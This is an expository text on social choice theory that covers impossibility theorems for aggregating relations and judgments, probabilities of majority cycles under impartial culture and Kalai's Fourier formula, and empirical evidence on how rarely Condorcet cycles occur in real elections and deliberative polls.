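Four profiles show that every unanimous, grounded and edge-independent rule that preserves connectedness is a dictatorship. C, C₁ and C₂ stand for winning coalitions in the first three rows, and C stands for any coalition in the last row.

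| Everyone accepts | Nobody accepts | Other comparisons | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| xRz | zRy | C accepts xRy and yRz | C wins for yRz |
| xRz | yRz | C accepts xRy and zRy | C wins for zRy |
| – | yRz | C₁ accepts xRy, C₂ accepts xRz, and members of both accept zRy | the overlap of C₁ and C₂ wins |
| xRy and xRz | – | C accepts yRz and everyone else accepts zRy | C or its complement wins |

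In the first row, for example, the group accepts xRz by unanimity and xRy because C wins. Connectedness then requires y and z to be related, and groundedness rules out zRy. So the group accepts yRz, which only the members of C support. The winning coalitions therefore form an ultrafilter, and if there are finitely many people, one person decides every comparison.

Endriss and Grandi use only the first kind of contagion here. With exactly three items, it leads from xRy to yRz to zRx and back to xRy, so it never reaches yRx. The profile in the second row fills this gap.

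Connectedness is a weaker requirement than completeness, since every complete relation is connected, but it is harder to preserve. A rule that preserves completeness only has to work when everyone's relation is complete, while one that preserves connectedness must also work when people relate very few items, and their relations may conflict when combined.

### Groupings of items

An equivalence relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. It divides items into groups, where xRy means "x belongs with y". Suppose three botanists each sort the same three plants into families, and a majority vote decides whether each pair belongs together.

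| Botanist | Families | x with y | y with z | x with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, y and z together | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | x and y together, z apart | yes | no | no |
| 3 | y and z together, x apart | no | yes | no |
| Majority | – | yes | yes | no |

The majority places y in the same family as x and in the same family as z, but keeps x and z apart, so the result is not a grouping.

Boris Mirkin studied this problem in 1975, and Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein returned to it in *Aggregation of Equivalence Relations* (1986). With at least three items, the only unanimous, grounded and edge-independent rules that always return a grouping are oligarchies, in which two items belong together only if every oligarch puts them together. If all three botanists are oligarchs, each plant forms its own family. Large oligarchies tend to put each item in a group of its own. Three items can be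 grouped in five ways, two of which put a given pair together. If ten people choose their groupings independently and at random, the chance that they all put that pair together is about one in 9,500.

Endriss and Grandi derive this theorem from contagion and implication, but one step of their proof needs a different profile for groupings. To show that a larger coalition wins, they assign some people a relation that contains e₁ and e₃ but not e₂. No grouping can do this, because if x belongs with both y and z, then y belongs with z. Suppose that C wins and D contains C. Let the members of C put x, y and z together, the other members of D put only x and y together, and everyone else keep all three apart. Because C wins, the group puts y with z and x with z, so it must also put x with y. Exactly the members of D put x with y, so D wins.

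Groupings also show why we need to test a combination of properties as a whole. Every equivalence relation is connected, yet the intersection rule preserves equivalence relations. Connectedness requires yRz or zRy, but in a symmetric relation each implies the other, so the combination is not disjunctive.

The theorem matters for consensus clustering, in which analysts run several clustering algorithms on the same data and then look for a compromise. They may want to exclude the clustering that leaves every data point by itself from both the inputs and the result, because it is useless. With four or more data points, this exclusion leaves only dictatorships. Endriss and Grandi conclude that the same is true for three points, but it is not. Suppose there are three algorithms, and the compromise puts two points together exactly when an odd number of algorithms do. Each remaining clustering of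 three points puts either one pair or all three pairs together, which is an odd number. The sum of three odd numbers is odd, so the result also puts one or three pairs together. It is therefore a valid clustering, and no algorithm is a dictator.

### Judgments on linked propositions

In judgment aggregation, people answer yes or no to several logically connected questions. Suppose three judges must decide whether there was a contract (p), whether the defendant broke its terms (q), and whether both are true ("p and q"), which would make the defendant liable.

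| Judge | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts p and q separately and rejects them together. This is known as the doctrinal paradox.

The answers are the same as the botanists' and as those of voters with the rankings xyz, zxy and yzx to the questions "x over y?", "y over z?" and "x over z?". For the voters, the majority answers form Condorcet's cycle. The three problems differ only in which combinations of answers are consistent. Of the eight possible combinations, six describe a linear order of three alternatives, five describe a grouping of three items, and four are consistent answers about p, q and "p and q".

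Majority voting fails in all three because each has three answers that are inconsistent together, although any two of them are consistent. Two majorities always share a member, so the group can never accept two answers that contradict each other. But three majorities may have no member in common. With an odd number of people, majority voting is therefore certain to give a consistent result exactly when every inconsistent set of answers contains two that contradict each other. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, credit this result to Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe.

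### Dokow and Holzman's theorem

Dokow and Holzman asked which sets of consistent answers allow only dictatorial rules for combining people's answers. A rule must give consistent answers to all the questions, decide each question using only people's answers to it, and adopt any answer that everyone gives. We assume that either answer to each question is consistent with some answers to the others.

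A set of answers is minimally inconsistent if the answers cannot all be correct but leaving out any one of them makes the rest consistent. Each answer in such a set can force the opposite of another, given the remaining answers. For example, "yes to p", "yes to q" and "no to 'p and q'" are minimally inconsistent, so given "yes to q", "yes to p" forces "yes to 'p and q'". The problem is totally blocked if chains of such steps lead from every answer to every other answer, including from yes to no and from no to yes on the same question.

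These steps have the same effect as contagion. If answer u can force answer v, every coalition that wins for u also wins for v. In a totally blocked problem, the same coalitions therefore win for every answer.

A problem is affine if all its restrictions concern whether the number of yeses is odd or even. For instance, consistent answers about p, q and "p if and only if q" always contain one yes or three. In an affine problem, a group of three people can answer yes to each question exactly when an odd number of them do, and the result is always consistent.

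Dokow and Holzman proved that dictatorships are the only rules for every finite number of people exactly when the problem is totally blocked and not affine. If either condition fails, any group of three or more people has a rule without a dictator.

| Questions | Consistent combinations | Totally blocked | Affine | Available rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x over y, y over z, x over z | 6 of 8 | yes | no | dictatorships |
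| x with y, y with z, x with z | 5 of 8 | no | no | oligarchies |
| p, q, "p and q" | 4 of 8 | no | no | oligarchies |
| p, q, "p if and only if q" | 4 of 8 | yes | yes | parity rules |
| p, q, "p and q", "p or q" | 4 of 16 | yes | no | dictatorships |

For p, q and "p and q", no chain leads from a no to a yes. If the three judges are oligarchs, the court answers no to all three questions, since at least one judge rejects each proposition. These answers are consistent, but the rule favours one side, because one judge's doubt is enough for the court to find no contract even if the other two are sure there was one.

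Adding "p or q" removes this possibility. Suppose one oligarch accepts p but not q, and another accepts q but not p. Both accept "p or q", so the group does too, but it rejects both p and q. Here a chain can lead from a no to a yes, because once "p or q" is accepted, rejecting p forces acceptance of q.

A parity rule selects an odd number of people and answers yes to a question when an odd number of them answer yes. Suppose our three judges give the same answers on p and q as before, but now judge "p if and only if q" instead of "p and q". Judge 1 accepts it and the other two reject it. A parity rule covering all three then rejects p and q, although two judges accept each, and accepts the equivalence, although two reject it. Any judge who changes an answer reverses the group's answer, even if the judge now agrees with the others. Dokow and Holzman call this way of avoiding dictatorship narrow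 and unattractive. Nehring and Puppe had already shown that total blockedness alone is enough for dictatorship if extra support for an answer must never count against it.

### Rankings as answers to questions

We can treat a ranking as a set of judgments by asking, for each pair of alternatives, whether x ranks above y. If there are no ties, "no" means that y ranks above x. With k alternatives, there are k(k − 1)/2 questions and k! consistent sets of answers.

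The comparisons "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x" are minimally inconsistent, so "x over y", given "y over z", forces "x over z". In the contagion lemma, a coalition's power spread through six steps of this kind, which form a chain through all six comparisons of x, y and z. With more alternatives, we can move between sets of three that share a pair, so the problem is totally blocked.

The problem of ranking k alternatives is not affine either, because the number of consistent combinations in an affine problem is always a power of two, whereas there are k! rankings, and k! is divisible by three whenever k is at least three. Arrow's theorem for linear orders follows. The failure to be affine also explains why the parity rule for three people, which works for "p if and only if q", produced a cycle from the rankings xyz, xzy and zxy.

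Weak orders need a further step because people may be indifferent. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, let people and the group leave some questions unanswered. The two conditions that imply dictatorship without abstentions imply oligarchy when abstentions are allowed. They derive both Arrow's theorem for weak orders and Gibbard's oligarchy theorem from this more general model.

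*Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) extends these characterisations to rules that need not adopt unanimous answers, and covers questions with more than two possible answers. Its main results have a computer-checked proof in Lean.

### Relations among three or more items

Some relations cannot be reduced to pairs. "Candidate x stands between w and y" involves three candidates, and a seating order for a round table involves everyone at it. *Aggregating Relational Structures* (Bisht and Kuber, 2019) extends the three features to relations among k items, where k is at least three.

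Suppose three voters place four candidates from left to right as wxyz, wzxy and xyzw, and the group votes on who stands in the middle of each set of three.

| Candidates | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w, x, y | x | x | y | x |
| x, y, z | y | x | y | y |
| w, x, z | x | z | z | z |
| w, y, z | y | z | z | z |

The first two majorities imply the order wxyz or its reverse. In either case x stands between w and z, but a majority puts z between w and x.

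Bisht and Kuber prove that with at least k + 1 items, properties that are both contagious and implicative again lead to oligarchies, and those that are also disjunctive lead to dictatorships. As before, the rule must be unanimous and grounded, and must decide each combination of items solely from who accepts it. The conclusion covers combinations of k different items. The extra item is necessary because contagion spreads a coalition's power by replacing one item at a time.

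The overlap argument also applies to betweenness. If x is between w and y, and y is between x and z, then x is between w and z. Suppose C₁ wins for the first statement and C₂ for the second. Let the members of both report wxyz, those only in C₁ report zwxy, those only in C₂ report xyzw, and everyone else report ywzx. The group accepts the first two statements and must therefore accept the third, which only the members of both coalitions support, so their overlap also wins. One of any three candidates must be between the other two, so one side of every two-way split wins as well, and the result is a dictator.

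If a group combines several relations at once, each can have its own dictator. For example, one person might decide the candidates' order from left to right, while another decides how to seat them at dinner.

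## How often transitivity fails

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a rule fails on at least one profile, and that profile might never occur. To estimate how often majority rule fails, theorists usually start with a model called impartial culture, in which voters choose their rankings independently and every linear order is equally likely.

### Three alternatives

With three voters and three alternatives, a majority cycle occurs only if the voters' rankings are xyz, yzx and zxy, or xzy, zyx and yxz. Each set of rankings can be assigned to the three voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 1 in 18, produce a cycle.

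The probability rises from 5.6% with three voters to 6.9% with five, 7.8% with nine and 8.7% with 101. Guilbaud calculated in 1952 that it approaches about 8.77% as the number of voters grows.

To derive this limit, consider the questions "x over y?", "y over z?" and "z over x?". In a cycle, all three majority answers are the same. Otherwise, exactly one of the three pairs of answers matches. Let P be the probability of a cycle, and q the probability that two given majority answers match. The average number of matching pairs is then 3P + (1 − P), which must equal 3q, so

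P = (3q − 1)/2.

Only two of the six rankings, xyz and zyx, give the same answer to the first two questions. A voter's two answers therefore match with probability 1/3 and differ with probability 2/3, so their correlation is −1/3. With many voters, the leads in the two votes approximately follow a joint normal distribution with the same correlation. Mossel (2020) uses this approximation in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* to find the limit. The two majority answers match with probability 1 − arccos(−1/3)/π, or about 0.392, and the formula gives P ≈ 0.0877.

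### Four or more alternatives

With three alternatives and an odd number of voters, the majority relation is transitive exactly when there is a majority winner, an alternative that beats every other. With four alternatives, there can be a majority winner even when the relation is not transitive. The following table gives the probability of each possible pattern for four alternatives under impartial culture.

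| Majority relation on four alternatives | Three-way cycles | With three voters | With very many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ranking | 0 | 83.0% | 73.9% |
| One alternative beats the other three, which form a cycle | 1 | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Three alternatives form a cycle, and all beat the fourth | 1 | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| All four alternatives form a cycle | 2 | 5.2% | 9.0% |

In a large electorate, the majority relation is therefore intransitive about 26% of the time, but it lacks a majority winner only 17.5% of the time.

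The 17.5% is exactly twice P, the probability of a cycle among three alternatives. Four alternatives contain four sets of three, so the average number of three-way cycles is 4P. The patterns in the second and third rows are equally likely, because reversing every voter's ranking turns one into the other. If each has probability a, and the four-way cycle, which contains two three-way cycles, has probability b, then 2a + 2b = 4P. The probability that there is no majority winner is a + b, or 2P.

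Simulations with 25 voters show how quickly majority winners become rarer as alternatives are added:

| Alternatives | No majority winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4% |
| 4 | 16.6% |
| 5 | 24.2% |
| 7 | 35.7% |
| 10 | 47.5% |

Transitive rankings disappear faster as the number of alternatives grows. Among ten alternatives, about ten of the 120 sets of three form a cycle on average. With 40 alternatives and very many voters, the chance of a transitive ranking is below 5%. The 40 alternatives can be divided into ten groups of four, and the whole ranking can be transitive only if the ranking within each group is. Under impartial culture, the groups are independent and each is transitive with probability 0.739, so all ten are transitive with probability 0.739¹⁰, or about 4.9%.

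### How much depends on equal likelihood

Even a small departure from equal likelihood changes these figures. Suppose each voter chooses xyz with probability 0.2 and each of the other five rankings with probability 0.16. A voter then has a 0.52 probability of preferring x to y, and the same probability of preferring y to z and of preferring x to z. With 10,001 voters, a cycle would require a majority to hold the opposite of at least one of these preferences, and its probability is only about 1 in 30,000.

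A tilt in another direction has the opposite effect. If xyz, yzx and zxy each have probability 0.2 and the other three rankings share the rest equally, a cycle becomes almost certain as the electorate grows. Impartial culture is therefore not the case in which cycles are most likely. It describes an electorate that doesn't favor any ranking, so every pairwise vote is close to a tie and chance decides the majorities.

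If we drop the assumption that voters choose independently and instead treat every way of dividing the electorate among the six rankings as equally likely, the probability of a cycle in a large electorate is 6.25%.

### Kalai's formula

*A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem* (Kalai, 2002) extended the calculation from majority rule to other rules that decide pair by pair. Suppose n people have random linear orders over three alternatives. We write each person's answer to "x over y?" as 1 for yes and −1 for no. A function f turns the n answers into a collective answer, also 1 or −1, and the rule uses the same f for "y over z?" and "z over x?". To treat the alternatives alike, the collective answer must also reverse when everyone reverses theirs.

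For each set T of people, the Fourier coefficient f̂(T) is the average of f times the product of the answers of the people in T, taken over all 2ⁿ possible lists of answers. These numbers are the coefficients we get by writing f as a polynomial. O’Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives the polynomial for majority rule with three voters, whose answers are a₁, a₂ and a₃:

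f = ½a₁ + ½a₂ + ½a₃ − ½a₁a₂a₃.

Kalai's formula for the probability of a cycle is

P = 1/4 + (3/4)S,

where S is the sum of (−1/3)ᵗ f̂(T)² over all sets T, and t is the number of people in T.

The proof uses the fact that if a, b and c are each 1 or −1, then (1 + ab + bc + ca)/4 is 1 when all three are equal and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, P is therefore 1/4 plus 3/4 of the average product of two collective answers. When we multiply out the polynomials for these two answers, the product of two terms averages to zero if they involve different sets of people. If they involve the same set, each person in it contributes a factor of −1/3, the correlation found above.

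For a dictator, the only non-zero coefficient is 1, on the set containing only the dictator, so S = −1/3 and P = 0. For majority rule with three voters, each single-voter set contributes (−1/3)(1/4) to S, and the set of all three voters contributes (−1/27)(1/4). So S = −7/27 and P = 1/18, which agrees with the count of 12 profiles in 216.

The formula also shows how often a cycle occurs under each of the eight rules for three people in D'Antoni's proof of Arrow's theorem:

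| Rule | Squared coefficients | S | Probability of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy person 1 | 1 on {1} | −1/3 | 0 |
| Follow the majority | 1/4 on each single person, 1/4 on all three together | −7/27 | 1/18 |
| Reverse person 1 unless all agree | 1/4 on each single person, 1/4 on all three together | −7/27 | 1/18 |
| Follow the minority unless all agree | 1 on all three together | −1/27 | 2/9 |

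### Why only a dictator avoids cycles completely

The squared coefficients always sum to 1 because f² is 1. The lowest possible weight (−1/3)ᵗ is −1/3, which applies to sets of one person. S is therefore at least −1/3, and P is zero only if all the non-zero coefficients belong to sets of one person.

In that case, f is a sum of terms cᵢaᵢ, one for each person i. If person i changes their answer, f changes by 2cᵢ, up or down. Since f can only be 1 or −1, cᵢ must be 0, 1 or −1. The squares of the coefficients sum to 1, so exactly one person has a non-zero coefficient, and the rule either copies or reverses that person's ranking. Unanimity excludes reversal, so the rule must copy the ranking, which proves Arrow's theorem for the rules that the formula covers.

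Among rules that spread power widely, majority rule is good at avoiding cycles. A voter's influence is the probability that changing their answer would change the result. Mossel's lecture notes show that if every voter has very little influence and the rule is equally likely to answer yes or no, the probability of a cycle can't be much below 8.77%, the limiting probability under majority rule.

Grouping voters can make cycles more common. Suppose nine voters are split into three districts of three. Each district decides between each pair of alternatives by majority vote, and the alternative that wins the most districts prevails. The probability of a cycle is then 10.1%, compared with 7.8% if all nine vote together.

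### Quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem

A rule without a dictator might produce cycles so rarely that they wouldn't matter in practice. With three alternatives and n people, Arrow's theorem by itself guarantees only that at least one of the 6ⁿ profiles of linear orders produces a cycle. If all profiles are equally likely, a single profile has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁸ for 100 people.

For rules that treat the alternatives alike, Kalai's formula gives a much stronger guarantee. Since such a rule reverses its answer when everyone does, only sets with an odd number of people have non-zero coefficients. Let w be the sum of the squared coefficients on sets of three or more. Each of these sets has a weight of at least −1/27, so

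P ≥ 1/4 − (1 − w)/4 − w/36 = 2w/9.

Ehud Friedgut, Kalai and Assaf Naor proved that if w, the probability of a cycle, is small, the rule nearly always copies or nearly always reverses one person's ranking. A rule that differs substantially from copying or reversing any one person's ranking therefore has a substantial probability of producing a cycle, however many people vote.

*A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) extended this to all pairwise independent rules that always rank every pair strictly, even if they treat pairs differently. Wilson's results imply that, with three alternatives, the only such rules that never produce a cycle are those that copy or reverse one person's ranking and those that always put the same alternative first or last. If a rule differs from each of these rules on at least a share ε of profiles, the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of a cycle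 that depends on ε but not on the number of people.

*A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Keller, 2010) greatly improved the bound. In the following table, k is the number of alternatives, and C is a positive constant that may differ between rows.

| Result | Rules | The probability of a cycle is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai | three alternatives, treated alike | Cε |
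| Mossel | three alternatives, pairwise independent | exp(−C/ε²¹) |
| Keller | k alternatives, pairwise independent | C(ε/k²)³ |

Keller also shows that the power of three is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. Consider a rule that always ranks y over x. It also ranks y over z and z over x unless an unusually large majority disagrees, which happens with probability ε for each pair. A cycle requires both exceptions, so that z beats y and x beats z. If the exceptions were independent, a cycle would have probability ε². But voters who prefer z to y tend to rank z high and are less likely to prefer x to z, so the probability of a cycle is roughly ε³.

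According to *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020), these results mean that we can't escape Arrow's conclusion by ignoring a vanishing share of profiles. The results give no useful numerical estimates because Keller's constant is extremely small. They also count all profiles equally, so they don't predict how often cycles occur among real voters.

### Surveys and ranked ballots

Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed studies of 265 elections, large and small, that reported 25 cases of the paradox, or 9.4%. This is close to the figure for random rankings of three alternatives, but researchers are more likely to publish a case study if it contains a cycle. Van Deemen concluded that the paradox's practical importance was still unsettled. An earlier survey, *Condorcet's Paradox* (Gehrlein, 2006), found that cycles occurred in real elections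 but did not seem widespread.

Larger datasets avoid some of this selection by including every election for which suitable data exist. Barbaro and Kurella studied 253 elections held in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. Survey respondents rated parties or candidates from 0 to 10, which gives a ranking for each respondent, possibly with ties. A cycle prevented a majority winner in only one election, Peru's 2011 presidential election, and that cycle disappeared when the researchers weighted the responses to correct for groups the survey under-represented.

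Barbaro and Kurella also looked for cycles below the winner. Only five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates in the elections formed a cycle. Random rankings would have produced about 710 cycles.

*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) analysed ranked ballots instead of surveys. Its American data cover 510 public elections from 2004 to 2024 and 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. The next table shows how many elections in each of its datasets had no majority winner.

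| Dataset | Elections or polls | No majority winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 | 1.3% |
| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 0 | 0% |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 5,884 | 26.4% |

The American elections had five candidates on average, and if voters ranked the candidates at random, about a quarter of five-candidate elections would have no majority winner. These counts omit elections with a cycle below the winner, so they do not measure how often the whole majority relation was transitive.

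Both American exceptions were close. In the 2021 Minneapolis City Council election in Ward 2, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters had moved Arab above Worlobah, Arab would have beaten every other candidate. In the 2022 school board election in Oakland's District 4, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Worlobah and Hutchinson won the official counts, which eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices in each round.

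The internet polls look very different partly because most are small. Those with a majority winner had 33 voters and nine alternatives on average. In small polls, ties can also prevent any alternative from beating all the others, so 26.4% overstates the frequency of cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, examined an earlier set of polls and found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300.

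Committees and legislatures may resemble the small polls more than they resemble mass elections. Eerik Lagerspetz found two or possibly three cycles in ten presidential elections by Finland's electoral college. Such bodies seldom record their members' full rankings, so researchers usually have to infer them from votes and speeches. This is why Riker's historical examples are so disputed.

### Incomplete ballots

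Many voters rank only some of the candidates. Researchers commonly assume that a voter prefers every ranked candidate to every unranked one and has no preference among the unranked. This assumption can hide a cycle or create one.

The nine voters used earlier to compare voting rules illustrate both effects. Four have the ranking xyz, three have yzx and two have zxy, which gives a majority cycle. If each voter lists only a first choice, x beats y by 4 to 3, y beats z by 3 to 2, and x beats z by 4 to 2, so there is no cycle. Ballots with a single name can never produce a cycle, because majority comparisons then rank the candidates by their number of first choices.

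Suppose the last two voters switch to zyx, which, as before, makes the majority ranking yzx. If these two voters list only z, they no longer count in the comparison of x and y, and x beats y 4 to 3. But y still beats z 7 to 2 and z still beats x 5 to 4, so the incomplete ballots create a cycle that the full rankings don't produce.

Barbaro and Kurella faced a similar problem with missing ratings. They first placed unrated parties at the bottom, then repeated the analysis with each party's median rating in place of the missing ones. The choice sometimes changed which party won but did not meaningfully affect how often cycles occurred.

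### Why cycles are rare in elections

Large surveys contain virtually every possible ranking, so the domain restrictions that guarantee transitivity do not explain these results by themselves. The results depend on how common each ranking is. Barbaro and Kurella tested whether each party or candidate was equally likely to occupy every position in voters' rankings, and rejected that hypothesis in 1,422 of 1,429 cases. Respondents generally gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on a left-right scale, and were less likely to put centrist parties last.

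The closest three-party contest in their data was in the Netherlands in 2017. The centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks. A cycle would arise, for example, if the first two results were reversed and the third stayed the same. But only about 5% of respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third, which is the only strict ranking that supports both reversals. About 80% had single-peaked rankings. Narrow majorities alone therefore do not make a cycle likely.

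Cycles are rare even though voters do not judge parties on a single scale. A statistical analysis of the ratings found three underlying dimensions in 49% of the elections and two in another 34%. The rarity of cycles is consistent with McKelvey's theorem, because an election offers only a few points in the space of policies.

### Whether discussion makes rankings more orderly

Discussion may also bring people's rankings closer to single-peakedness without making them agree on what to choose. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tests this idea using nine Deliberative Polls on thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas and whether Australia should become a republic. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, receive balanced briefing material, spend a weekend discussing the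 issues and questioning experts, and answer the questionnaire again.

For each issue, the researchers looked for the axis on which the largest share of participants had single-peaked rankings. With three alternatives and no ties, this share is always at least two-thirds, because at least one alternative comes last in no more than a third of the rankings. With four alternatives, it can be as low as one-third.

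The share rose by 10.1 percentage points on average. The increase was largest on issues that had received little public attention:

| Public attention before the event | Issues | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +14.1 |
| Moderate | 3 | +11.6 |
| High | 3 | −0.6 |

Participants seem to have come closer to agreeing on what the choice was about, such as how much extra to pay for cleaner electricity. They did not generally agree more on which alternative was best. By the researchers' measure, agreement on first choices rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average.

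Learning appears to have contributed to the rise in single-peaked rankings. List and colleagues divided the participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. The share with single-peaked rankings rose by 14.7 percentage points among the better informed and by 5.2 among the rest. This comparison can't establish that knowledge caused the difference, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

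An experiment within the poll in New Haven, Connecticut, gives stronger evidence that the discussions mattered. Half the participants discussed the local airport first and then how towns should share tax revenue, while the other half discussed the topics in the opposite order. The results suggest that most of the increase came from the discussions at the event rather than from the briefing material or conversations beforehand.
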